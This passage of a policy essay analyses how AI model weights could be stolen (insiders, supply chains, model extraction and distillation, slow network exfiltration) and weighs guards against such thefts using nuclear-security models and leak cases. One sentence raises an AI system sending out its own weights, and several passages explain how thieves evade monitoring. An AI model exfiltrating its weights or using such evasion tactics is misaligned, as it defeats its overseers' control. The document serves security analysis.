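
A supplier can also give an attacker a way in. The thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into the systems of its heating and ventilation contractor, then used the contractor's access to Target's network. Attackers may also tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A guard would see an ordinary delivery with the right paperwork and let it in.

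An AI system with access to its own weights and an outside connection could also send them out without a human thief.

### When the thief works there

The five human intelligence techniques all rely on people or organizations with legitimate access. An attacker may bribe or blackmail an employee, get his own candidate hired, pressure the organization, or use access the organization has approved. The guard at the entrance then sees someone he recognizes, with a working badge.

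An insider can take the weights in roughly two ways. He can copy them onto a drive and carry it out, or he can send them over the network to an account he controls. A guard who searches people as they leave has some chance of finding the drive, but he won't find anything on an employee who sent the files from his desk.

Sometimes an employee helps a thief without knowing it. Some organizations keep their most sensitive computers on an isolated network with no internet connection, but staff still have to move files in and out. RAND cited a review by the security company ESET of 17 families of malicious software, spanning 15 years, that used USB devices to reach such networks. ESET suspected that states were behind all of them. Shooting an employee who unknowingly carried an infected USB stick past the guard would be a terrible mistake.

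### When there is an intruder

Fences and guards are meant to stop the six remaining techniques. Two of them, armed break-in and military takeover, involve violence or an open threat of it. Under the ordinary rule, guards can usually shoot armed attackers to defend their own lives, whatever the attackers came for. Special authority to kill to protect weights would therefore matter mainly for the other four, in which an intruder may be unarmed and trying not to be noticed.

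Such an intruder might not take anything. RAND pointed out that a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of the device it is plugged into. An intruder who leaves something like that behind could be miles away when the copying begins. Guards who caught him in the act would prevent the theft, but they would see only a man with a cable, and it might take a specialist to tell what the cable was for.

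An intruder who takes hardware may not get usable weights from it. An AI chip's memory empties when it loses power, and encrypted files on a drive are of little use without the keys. RAND listed encrypting stored weights, as well as the company can manage, among its most basic protections. A careful thief would also want the keys, which he would probably have to get over the network or from an insider.

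### Imitation through the public interface

In two of the AI-specific techniques, the attacker opens an ordinary customer account and sends the model a great many questions, without needing a file or a break-in.

In model extraction, a thief tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. Each answer depends on the weights and so reveals a little about them. Researchers have recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models this way. These tables of numbers link words to a model's internal calculations and are only one component of the model. Recovering a whole model is a much larger task, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed on whether it was practical, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

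In model distillation, the attacker collects the model's answers and uses them to train his own model to behave similarly. The new model has different weights and may be smaller or less capable, but it can reproduce much of what made the original valuable. Unlike someone who copies the weights file, the attacker needs chips and expertise to train the new model.

Distillation is even less like the theft described in the deadly-force rules than copying is, because the imitator never gets the developer's files. He may have broken his contract with the developer, but he did so by asking questions that the developer's own servers answered. A guard at the data center would see nothing, and even perfect protection of the files would not prevent distillation.

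### How long a copy takes

The time a thief needs to copy a one-terabyte model, with a trillion weights at one byte each, depends on the speed of the connection. Network engineers measure speed in bits per second, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

copying time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so transferring it at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The table lists the times for other speeds and for a model stored in two bytes per weight.

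| Speed | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 185 days |

These times are minimums because they assume that the thief has the whole connection to himself. Copying the weights to a portable drive takes about as long as sending them over a network, if the drive can write as fast as the network can send. A thief can shorten either process by compressing the weights first, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

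IAPS called weights "uniquely defensible" because the files are so large. It argued that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving that much data in secret is harder than moving a short document. The point about memory is plainly right, since reading out a trillion weights at one per second would take more than 31,000 years.

Attackers can sometimes infer data from a machine's electrical or radio emissions, but many experts consider this far too slow for stealing something as large as a whole model. It may still be fast enough to steal an encryption key, which is tiny. The attacker could then copy the encrypted files by some other route and decrypt them.

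It is less certain whether anyone would notice a large transfer. A terabyte leaving a small office would stand out, but developers routinely move whole models between data centers, and one more transfer might look like normal work. A thief could also take a terabyte over three months at an average of about one megabit per second, roughly what a video call uses. IAPS itself noted that Chinese state hackers had stayed hidden in important American networks for months or even years.

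The argument from size is therefore strongest for a developer that monitors and caps its outgoing data. It is much weaker for a guard at the door, because a drive holding the whole model can weigh less than a phone.

### Known thefts and leaks

By early 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered. In the clearer case, someone posted the weights of Meta's Llama online in March 2023, days after Meta had begun sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. In both cases the weights had already left the developer's buildings with its permission, so guards there could not have prevented the leak.

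The best-known criminal case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. While still at Google, he had been in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and he had founded another.

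The trade secrets in Ding's case concerned Google's specialized chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. As far as the charges show, he did not take model weights. In a document he circulated in November 2023, his company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and said it needed only to "replicate and upgrade it".

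In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that in August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

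Ding's uploads resembled Sergey Aleynikov's at Goldman Sachs, but continued for about a year. A guard at Google would have had no reason to stop him, and the company could not rely on its badge records to know where he was. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding had an intern use his identification card to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting his company.

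The case is weaker evidence about weights than about documents. Two thousand pages, even with diagrams, would probably take up well under a gigabyte, less than a thousandth of the size of the model in the example above. Uploads that small are easy to miss. Sending a terabyte to a personal account would have been more likely to set off an alarm, which is the advantage IAPS had in mind.

Ding's conviction also does not establish whether anyone stole the weights of a leading model in 2025 or 2026. The public record is unreliable on this question. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. According to IAPS, most AI companies also had no duty to report security incidents, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had acted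 alone.

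## Can guards reach a thief before the copy is gone?

Guards can stop a thief only if he is on the site and they can reach him before he finishes. They may have time to catch an intruder who has to stand beside a server while it copies. They usually won't have time to catch an employee with a drive in his pocket, and they can't reach a thief who is working over the network. Engineers who design security for nuclear sites have a standard method for estimating the chance that guards will arrive in time, and most of it applies easily to weights.

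### Detect, delay and respond

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, publishes security guidance for governments. Its 2021 design handbook divides the protection of a site into three functions:

- Detection begins when a sensor, a search or a member of staff picks up a possible attack. It ends when somebody has judged the alarm to be genuine.
- Delay slows the intruder down, mostly with walls, doors and locks.
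- Response is the work of the guards, who have to interrupt the intruder and then stop him.

Delay helps the guards only if it comes after the first detection. A vault door that takes an hour to cut through gives them no extra time to respond if the first alarm sounds as the door opens. An early alarm doesn't help either if the intruder needs ten seconds to finish and the guards are five minutes away.

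Copying files makes no sound, and even a loud attack may go undetected if guards misunderstand what they hear. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Nuclear Security* that guards within easy hearing of an explosive charge might mistake where the sound came from, so that in effect nobody has detected the attack.

### The probability of interruption

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, also teaches nuclear security to foreign officials. Its course text, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2007), uses the example of an intruder who wants to destroy a pump. The guards need 120 seconds to respond, and each sensor can detect him as he finishes the step it covers.

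| Step | Time it takes | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 seconds | 0.1 | 308 seconds |
| Get through the outer door | 84 seconds | 0.6 | 224 seconds |
| Get through the wall | 120 seconds | 0.7 | 104 seconds |
| Get through the inner door | 84 seconds | 0.9 | 20 seconds |
| Destroy the pump | 20 seconds | 1.0 | None |

Only the fence and the outer door count, because only they leave the guards more than 120 seconds. The sensor on the inner door is much better than either, but by the time it goes off the intruder is 20 seconds from finishing. The probability of interruption is the chance that at least one of the useful sensors detects him:

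P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.64

The analyst multiplies in one more bracket for each additional sensor, up to the last sensor that still leaves guards enough time to respond. Sandia calls that sensor the critical detection point. The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently, which would be wrong if an intruder could silence them all by cutting one alarm line.

If the guards could respond in 40 seconds, the sensor on the wall would count too, and the probability would rise to about 0.89. The course text combines that faster response with a better sensor on the outer door and a pump that takes 50 seconds to destroy, which raises the probability to 0.9973 without any change to the guards' weapons.

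The example uses a simplified version of a method called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, or EASI. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, described it as simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The full method adds the chance that the alarm actually gets through to the guards, and it allows for uncertainty about how long everybody will take. For a single sensor, the calculation in the textbook appendix *EASI Model* comes to this:

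P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × P(guards arrive in time, given an alarm)

The analyst gets the last term by treating the intruder's remaining time and the guards' response time as bell curves. Suppose, for illustration, that the intruder has 150 seconds left on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and the guards need 120 on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The guards have 30 seconds to spare on average, but the standard deviation of that margin is 50 seconds, so the probability that they arrive in time is only about 0.73. If detection has a probability of 0.9 and communication 0.95, the probability of interruption is about 0.62. The simplified method would give 0.9, because the guards get there first on average.

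### What weapons add

Guards who arrive in time may still lose. Sandia therefore multiplies by a second probability:

P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization)

Neutralization means that the guards kill or capture the intruders, or make them surrender or flee. *Neutralization and System Effectiveness* (Paulus, 1988) defined the probability of neutralization as the likelihood that the guards win once they have interrupted the intruders and an armed engagement has begun. Because guards must interrupt intruders before they can neutralize them, the system's effectiveness cannot exceed its probability of interruption.

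Weapons and permission to use them affect almost only neutralization. Sandia's simple model estimates it from the numbers, weapons and arrival times of the two sides. The IAEA's 2025 guide, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, adds that analysts should take legal and regulatory requirements into account when estimating it. An Energy Department guard who may shoot an unarmed man carrying out plutonium has a better chance of stopping him than a private guard who may not, but permission to shoot doesn't help the guard arrive sooner.

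Armed guards can still hold attackers off for a while after the alarm has gone off. They may also deter people from trying, which the arithmetic above leaves out. The IAEA thinks that visible guards can deter attackers, but says that deterrence is hard to measure and that the absence of attacks on a site doesn't prove its guards deterred anyone. Guards can deter only people who would otherwise have come to the site.

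Sandia's 2007 course slides teach students to work out the two probabilities in separate models and then multiply them, but call this method "now-discredited." The course kept it because there was no time to teach a better one. By then, analysts preferred to write a detailed scenario and simulate the attack. Pickrell and colleagues recommend simulating the attack from beginning to end, as a contractor did for the Monticello nuclear plant in Minnesota, with 250 runs planned per scenario. They count a win for the guards whenever the attackers fail to complete their objectives. Their formula lowers the score slightly to account for the limited number of runs, so 250 wins out of 250 would score 96.8 percent.

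This criticism is about how analysts estimate the two numbers. It doesn't affect the ceiling, because guards who never reach the thief can't stop him in a simulation either.

### Three thefts compared

The probabilities in these three cases are illustrative and do not describe any real site.

In the first, raiders break into a vault that holds plutonium. They pass two sensors, each with a 0.9 probability of detecting them, and the delay remaining after either sensor is longer than the guards' response time. The probability of interruption is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99. If the guards then win 80 percent of the time, the system is effective with a probability of about 0.79. Better weapons and clearer permission to fire might raise the guards' chance of winning to 95 percent, which would raise effectiveness to 0.94. With a gain that large, it is easy to see why the people who wrote the nuclear rules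 cared about what guards were allowed to do.

Suppose an employee has copied a model's weights onto a drive and is walking out with it. He has a valid badge, so only a search at the exit might catch him, and the search finds the drive with a probability of 0.2. The guard who searches him is already there and needs no time to respond, but effectiveness still cannot exceed 0.2, because the guard can stop him only if the search finds the drive. Giving the guard a rifle and permission to use it would change very little, since an office worker caught with a drive will usually hand it over anyway.

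Better detection would help much more. Suppose software had a 0.7 probability of detecting the copying early enough for guards to reach the employee's desk. Together with the exit search, that would raise the probability of interruption to 1 − 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.76.

The last thief is in another country and copies the weights over the network. He never enters the site, so the guards' probability of interrupting him is zero. The IAEA notes that a detailed simulation is unnecessary when a simple calculation shows that guards cannot arrive in time, as it does here. Its guide leaves computer security to other publications, but it does consider cyberattacks that somebody combines with a physical attack, for example by feeding false pictures to the alarm station.

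| Theft | P(interruption) | P(effective) if guards win 80% of the time | P(effective) if guards always win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid on a vault | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Employee with a drive | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Thief on the network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sandia rates a whole site by its least protected path because it assumes an attacker will find it. By that standard, guards alone give a networked model no protection, however well they would defend against a raid. A real developer would also have encryption, access controls and monitoring on the network path. These might work well, but their effectiveness wouldn't depend on the guards.

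### After the thief has what he came for

A thief who has picked up plutonium still has to get out with it, and nuclear analysts count his exit as part of the time available to the guards. A training table from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, another Energy Department site, describes a theft that takes 130 seconds and guards who respond in 50. The thief enters the building at 55 seconds, has gathered the material by 95, leaves the building at 110 and crosses back over the perimeter at 130. If the alarm sounds as he enters the building, the guards arrive at 105 seconds, too late to keep him from picking up the material but before he leaves the building with it.

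Suppose he had come for an encryption key instead, and could send it out over a network connection as soon as he reached it. The theft would be over at 95 seconds, 10 seconds before the guards arrived.

A whole model takes longer to send. A terabyte takes at least 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, so guards who respond in 50 seconds could easily find the intruder still at the machine. This delay may be the guards' best advantage, but it helps only if something raises the alarm and the intruder has to stay during the transfer. If he has plugged in a device and left, the guards won't find him there.

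If a guard shoots someone who has already started a transfer, the copying continues until someone cuts the connection. Cutting the connection would stop the transfer without the shooting, and someone could probably do it from a desk before the guards entered the room.

### What an inventory can show

Nuclear sites count and measure their material regularly, partly because an employee might take it a little at a time. The IAEA gives a formula for that kind of theft:

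P(detection) = 1 − (chance of going unnoticed at every removal) × (chance of going unnoticed at every inventory) × (chance of going unnoticed at every exit)

Suppose an employee takes plutonium on five occasions, each with a 0.05 chance of detection, and hides it inside the site. Two inventories each have a 0.5 chance of revealing the loss. He then carries everything out at once, past a search with a 0.2 chance of finding it. With these numbers, which are again only illustrative, his overall chance of detection is about 0.85. Without the inventories it would be 0.38.

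That lower figure applies to someone who copies weights, because the original files are still there and staff would find nothing missing however often they took inventory. He also needs to copy the weights only once, which lowers his chance of detection to 0.24 on the same assumptions.

Server logs can fill part of this gap, because they may record who read the files and when. But somebody has to spot the unauthorized read among a great many legitimate ones, and an intruder who controls the machine may be able to change the log. Counting the hardware reveals a stolen backup drive, but not one that somebody borrowed, copied and put back.

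An inventory of plutonium is useful even when it comes too late to stop a theft. Investigators can use it to learn how much to look for. If a blackmailer claims to have five kilograms, the sites that hold plutonium can check the claim by measuring what they have. A developer couldn't check a similar claim about its weights this way, because copying them leaves every file in place.

### Pursuit and recovery

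If five kilograms of nuclear material are missing and the police find five kilograms in the thief's van, the thief has nothing left. The material is hard to replace, and he can't make more while he escapes. Guards therefore have a good reason to chase him, and it makes sense that the Energy Department's rule on deadly force extends to a thief who is escaping.

The police can also chase a man with a drive, and they may well catch him, but they can't easily establish that his drive holds the only copy. He might have uploaded the weights from his car or given a second drive to a friend, and either copy would be as good as the one they seized. Sergey Aleynikov had put Goldman Sachs's code in several places, including his laptop. Recovering stolen plutonium takes it away from the thief, but investigators who found only Aleynikov's laptop would have left the other copies usable.

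Pursuing the thief is still worthwhile, because an arrest in the first hour may come before the thief has copied anything. But the chance of this falls quickly, and even after an arrest nobody can be sure that no copy was made. Some people may see this as a reason to use force earlier, though whether it could justify killing is a separate question.

### A copy that is still inside the fence

One kind of weight theft resembles the theft of plutonium. Suppose a developer keeps a model on computers with no outside connection, at a fenced, guarded site. An employee copies the weights onto a drive, and an alarm goes off while the drive is still on the site. No earlier copy has left, and he cannot transmit this one.

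For now, the stolen copy is in a known area and has to get past a person to leave. Guards can close the gates and search everyone. If they find the drive and it holds the only stolen copy, they have fully recovered the weights.

Whether guards can reach a thief in time depends on the alarm. The inventory won't raise it, so it has to come from computer monitoring or from a colleague who saw something. Without an alarm, the employee faces only the usual exit search, and the result of the calculation is 0.2 again.

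The drive is also harder to find than plutonium would be. In an example in its 2025 guide, the IAEA rates the chance of sensing nuclear material hidden on a person at the exit as very high, because radiation detectors back up the manual search. A drive full of weights gives off nothing that distinguishes it from any other drive. In the same example, if an insider throws the material over the fence, the chance of sensing it is only moderate and the chance of recognizing what happened is low. A small drive would be at least as easy to throw. If the employee has had time to make a second copy, the guards don't know how many drives they are looking for.

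With the gates closed, the guards have time to search, question people and wait for the police. Permission to kill would matter only if someone were about to get through the fence with the drive and nothing else could stop him. He would then be much like a man running with a bag of plutonium, provided the guards are right about what is on the drive and there isn't another drive.

Few commercial models could be in this position, because they need a connection to their customers and usually exist in more than one data center. The exception applies to a model that a developer or government keeps entirely on one isolated site, perhaps during research or before release, and only until the first copy gets out.

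## What happened when copyable secrets were kept behind armed guards?

For decades, American nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies have kept classified computer files on fenced sites with armed guards. In the best-known losses, an insider copied or printed the material and took it out unnoticed. Months or years usually passed before anyone discovered the loss, and those who did tended to be police, the FBI or the press.

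### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee was a scientist in X Division, the part of Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that designs thermonuclear weapons. He had clearance for nuclear weapons data and used the division's secure computers. The government's account of what he did comes from *Statement for the Record*, by the attorney general and the director of the FBI (Reno and Freeh, 2000). It is a prosecutor's account, and Lee's side disputed parts of it.

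In 1993 and 1994, Lee relabeled classified files as unclassified and moved them to an open part of the laboratory's network. X Division's scientists had no tape drives of their own then, so he copied the files onto tapes at a colleague's computer in another division. By 1997 the laboratory let staff attach tape drives to secure machines, and he made another tape directly. Downloading took nearly 40 hours in all, spread over 70 days. A guard at X Division's entrance would have had nothing to find in 1993 and 1994, because the files left the division over the network.

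Reno and Freeh put the amount of data at the equivalent of 400,000 pages. The FBI measured it at 806 megabytes, according to *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (Daté, 2000). That is less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model, and a connection of one gigabit per second could carry it in under seven seconds.

Nobody discovered the copying for more than five years. In March 1999, the FBI searched Lee's office in a separate investigation into a suspected leak of information about the W-88 nuclear warhead and found a list of the files. He had deleted most of the files in the preceding weeks. The network had recorded his transfers under his personal user number, so investigators could reconstruct what he had done once they knew to look.

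The government counted ten tapes that held classified data, seven of which were missing. Just before Lee pleaded guilty in September 2000, he revealed that he had copied at least some of the tapes, so 14 or more might be missing. The FBI had interviewed over 1,000 people without learning about the copies.

The laboratory's doors did keep Lee out once he lost his access. Officials barred him from his section of X Division on December 23, 1998. He tried to get in five times that evening, again at 3:30 the next morning, and 12 more times by February 10. Reno and Freeh report no successful attempt. But in January, the computer help desk reactivated his account on the division's server because nobody had told its staff about the ban, and he used it to delete files.

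It is less clear how much harm the copying did. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, and he pleaded guilty to one. They never charged him with espionage, as the Congressional Research Service's *China* notes, and the FBI found no direct evidence that he had given classified information to a foreign government. *China* also describes the information as "not classified at the time", while Reno and Freeh insisted it was classified as secret.

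In 1999 the energy secretary ordered Los Alamos and similar sites to make it physically impossible to move classified information onto unclassified systems or devices. Seven years later, Los Alamos had still not fully done so, according to the Energy Department's inspector general (Friedman 2007, *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman*).

### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

On May 7, 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from a vault in X Division. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which finds and disables nuclear devices, and held information that could have helped someone design a nuclear weapon.

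A wildfire forced the laboratory to evacuate the next day. Staff were supposed to report a possible security breach within eight hours, but the laboratory's director did not hear about the drives for more than three weeks. The department's security chief acknowledged to Congress that officials might have been trying to find the drives before admitting the loss, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000).

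On June 16, the drives turned up behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside X Division's security perimeter. Former senator Howard Baker and former representative Lee Hamilton reviewed the incident for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). They could not establish whether the drives had been stolen or had ever left the area, but thought they might have been missing since January.

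Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000) reported that the FBI planned lie-detector tests for 28 people who could enter the vault unescorted and 57 who could enter with an escort. These people apparently did not have to log in or out, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), so nobody knew when the drives had gone missing. Finding the drives did not rule out that someone had copied them.

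Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced that the department would start encrypting classified information on computer drives, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). Baker and Hamilton suggested that the laboratory also consider sign-out procedures, bar codes, rules requiring two people to be present, and self-destructing disks. They wanted the department to think of security as more than "guns, guards, gates" and to pay attention to employee morale. They recommended ending its "zero tolerance" policy so that people would report mistakes without fearing for their jobs.

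In 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos showed that two classified disks were missing. The laboratory virtually shut down. The energy secretary called for a halt to all of the department's operations that used classified removable drives and disks, according to AIP's *Abraham and Domenici on Los Alamos Investigation* (2004). Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had only recorded bar codes for them, according to the Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005). Any search of employees based on that inventory would have been for a theft that never happened.

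### The scanning project

From September 2005 to August 2006, an employee of a Los Alamos subcontractor scanned classified documents for an electronic archive. The employee worked in a vault-type room, a secure room that also held racks of classified computers. On October 17, 2006, county police answered a call at the employee's home, which led to a drug investigation. They found more than 200 classified documents on paper and a flash drive with images of classified documents.

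Other counts are higher. The campaign group POGO reported 408 documents on three memory sticks and another 456 pages on paper. The material had been outside the laboratory's control for between a few weeks and 13 months. Friedman told Congress that the laboratory might never have learned of the loss without the police.

Friedman's fuller inquiry, *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, explains how the worker could have made the copies. The computers in the racks had working USB ports, and staff had let the worker get to the computers to restart them. The worker could also use a high-speed classified printer, which the job did not require. Colleagues said the room was so noisy that they could not hear the printer running.

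The laboratory had already bought locks for the racks, but its managers decided not to use them on computers in vault-type rooms that contained no removable classified media. They apparently thought the room, which was meant to keep outsiders out, was protection enough. One laboratory official conceded that locking the racks could have prevented the download, which was made by someone who worked inside the room.

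Supervision was weak too. One security officer was responsible for a classified network that spanned 22 square miles and served about 150 users. The officer rarely visited the room and did not know about the scanning project. Across the laboratory, many people checked the security of computer systems they ran themselves.

In March and April 2006, staff in a computer discussion group at the laboratory had also pointed out that someone could easily plug a recording device into an open port. The department had told Congress after the 2004 scare that it would stop using desktop computers with USB ports, but it never carried out the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos does drug testing*.

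A guard who searched the worker's bag might have found the papers, and a thorough search might have found the flash drive, but Friedman's testimony mentions no such search. He recommended disabling unneeded ports, locking racks, limiting access, separating the jobs of administrator and security officer, monitoring computers more closely and making unannounced checks. The laboratory reported that it had secured nearly all the vulnerable ports and ordered staff to hand in flash drives, but Friedman's office did not have time to confirm this.

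### Edward Snowden and Harold Martin

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American government networks. Edward Snowden worked at its Hawaii site as a systems administrator employed by the computer company Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his first mass download to July 12, 2012.

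Snowden used ordinary downloading tools that the NSA kept on its network for administrators. He also searched colleagues' network drives and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details. The volume of data set off no alarm because moving data was part of his job. One fellow administrator noticed that Snowden was using an unusual amount of storage and asked him about it, but he gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

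In the spring of 2013, Edward Snowden moved to a job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk did not have the kind of computer he had been using to get files off the network, so he drove 20 minutes back to his old building after hours, though his new job gave him no reason to be there. A guard there would have seen a man with a clearance arriving at a place where he had worked for a year.

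Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 after telling his supervisor he needed medical leave. Booz Allen Hamilton began looking for him on June 3, when he failed to return, and reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first document the same day, almost 11 months after the mass downloads began.

The House Intelligence Committee says that Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents, a number that its press release, *Intelligence Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), calls an estimate. The committee was strongly critical of Snowden and did not interview him. It relied on officials who had read interviews with his colleagues instead of speaking to the colleagues itself. Its account of the copying is more useful here than its judgments of his character.

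According to the committee, a few fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced what he could take or stopped him altogether:

- automatic detection of downloading tools used for the wrong purpose;
- physically disabled ports and drives on the computers of staff who did not need them;
- a second person's involvement whenever anyone moved data onto removable media.

The NSA adopted these ideas in a program called Secure the Net, but carried it out slowly. Many of the improvements were unfinished in July 2014, and four were still unfinished in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of users with special access and did not consistently secure its server racks. Anne Neuberger, who became the agency's chief risk officer after the leaks, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025)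 that the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions involving sensitive data and monitoring its staff for unusual behavior.

Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked at the NSA, took secret papers and files home for about two decades. The FBI searched his house in Maryland in August 2016. Prosecutors said his storage devices held at least 50 terabytes, although much of that may have been unclassified. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to unlawfully keeping national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. His case suggests that the size of model weights offers only limited protection against theft, since a patient insider can accumulate a great deal of data.

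### What known failures can establish

These cases are good evidence that armed guards do not reliably stop insiders from copying secrets. The sites held some of the country's most sensitive secrets, and the people who took them didn't need violence or, in most cases, much technical skill. The accounts include no case of a guard or exit search catching a copy on its way out, or of anyone using or considering deadly force to stop one.

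Such catches may still have happened without being reported in the press, because a site that finds a flash drive in an employee's pocket can deal with it quietly. Physical controls don't reliably keep devices out. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General confirmed that somebody had taken unauthorized laptops into a restricted area at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant, in 2006.

We can learn much less about outsiders from these cases because, as the IAEA warns, a lack of attacks doesn't prove that guards deterred anyone. Suppose that 50 outsiders would have broken into a site to copy its files if it had no guards, and that five insiders copied files despite the guards. If the guards deterred all 50, the public record would show five insider thefts and no break-ins. It would show the same if no outsider had ever wanted to break in.

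Guards may also have deterred some insiders. An employee who expects a search at the exit may decide not to take anything, and nobody will record that decision. But there were probably more insider cases than are known. The police found the Los Alamos flash drive by chance, and Snowden's employer reported him only after he had left the country. An employee who copied files, kept quiet and was never investigated might not appear in any report.

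There is also some evidence that physical barriers help when a network is properly isolated, because a person then has to be on site to act, which gives the site a chance to stop him. Lee could not get back into X Division at Los Alamos once he had lost his access. Snowden had to return to a particular building to remove files, but nobody had given the guards in Hawaii a reason to question him.

The case for adopting the reforms is stronger than the evidence that they work. The inspector general and the House committee explained convincingly how locked racks, disabled ports and two-person approval would have obstructed the copying they investigated. But they were judging in hindsight, and both agencies left important measures unfinished for years. A fair test would compare similar sites with and without each measure, and with and without armed guards, but no government is likely to leave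 its nuclear weapon designs unguarded for such a test.

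## Could killing to stop a copy be necessary and proportionate?

Killing an unarmed person to stop a copy of model weights could be justified only in a very unusual case, if at all. The guard would need good reason to believe that the copy was the only one, that it would lead to many deaths if not stopped, and that nothing milder would stop it. Against armed attackers, ordinary self-defense is usually enough to justify deadly force.

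### Calls to guard AI like nuclear material

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the most direct comparison between AI laboratories and nuclear sites. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he writes that the laboratories working toward the most advanced AI are "more like private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than drug companies. For the riskiest models he wants government-audited data centers, a classification system that treats the models and the methods behind them as state secrets, and federal vetting and clearances for staff, but he does not mention armed guards. He would leave low-risk models unregulated, and he thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary.

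In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also draw on nuclear policy, but they compare uranium with AI chips. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking each chip and stopping smugglers. They group weights with secret knowledge about weapons, such as a recipe for a bioweapon. To protect weights, they recommend stronger logins, access only for staff who need it, programs to detect insider threats and fuller background checks.

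Hendrycks and colleagues aim to keep weights from well-funded terrorists and from insiders who believe everyone should have them. They argue that keeping out the most capable states could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers at American companies.

Other writers want more physical protection. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for data centers with no outside connection and physical security "on par with most secure military bases", including an on-site response team. Fortune reported in 2024 that the investor Marc Andreessen included "24×7 armed guards" among the Manhattan Project precautions he thought OpenAI needed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, describes growing calls for the government to help secure the laboratories,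 including calls for a new Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and his coauthors oppose such a project because they expect rival states to sabotage it.

The most detailed plan comes from a nonprofit task force that worked with security staff from AI companies. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. It requires a pair of interlocking doors at every entry and exit, two authorized people present at all times, and a response to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material.

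Nobody appears to have published an explicit proposal to let guards kill to protect weights, or an explicit argument against one. According to AI Frontiers, armed guards already control who enters and leaves the government's secure intelligence facilities. But a call for armed guards doesn't settle whether they may kill, because a guard can carry a gun without having permission to shoot someone for leaving with a document.

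### Why the last moment matters

An advocate of deadly force could build a serious case from what these writers believe. Suppose a model could guide a person with modest training through making a contagious pathogen. Hendrycks and his coauthors think that publicly releasing its weights may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build a bioweapon. RAND warned that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Nobody can recall the copies once they have spread.

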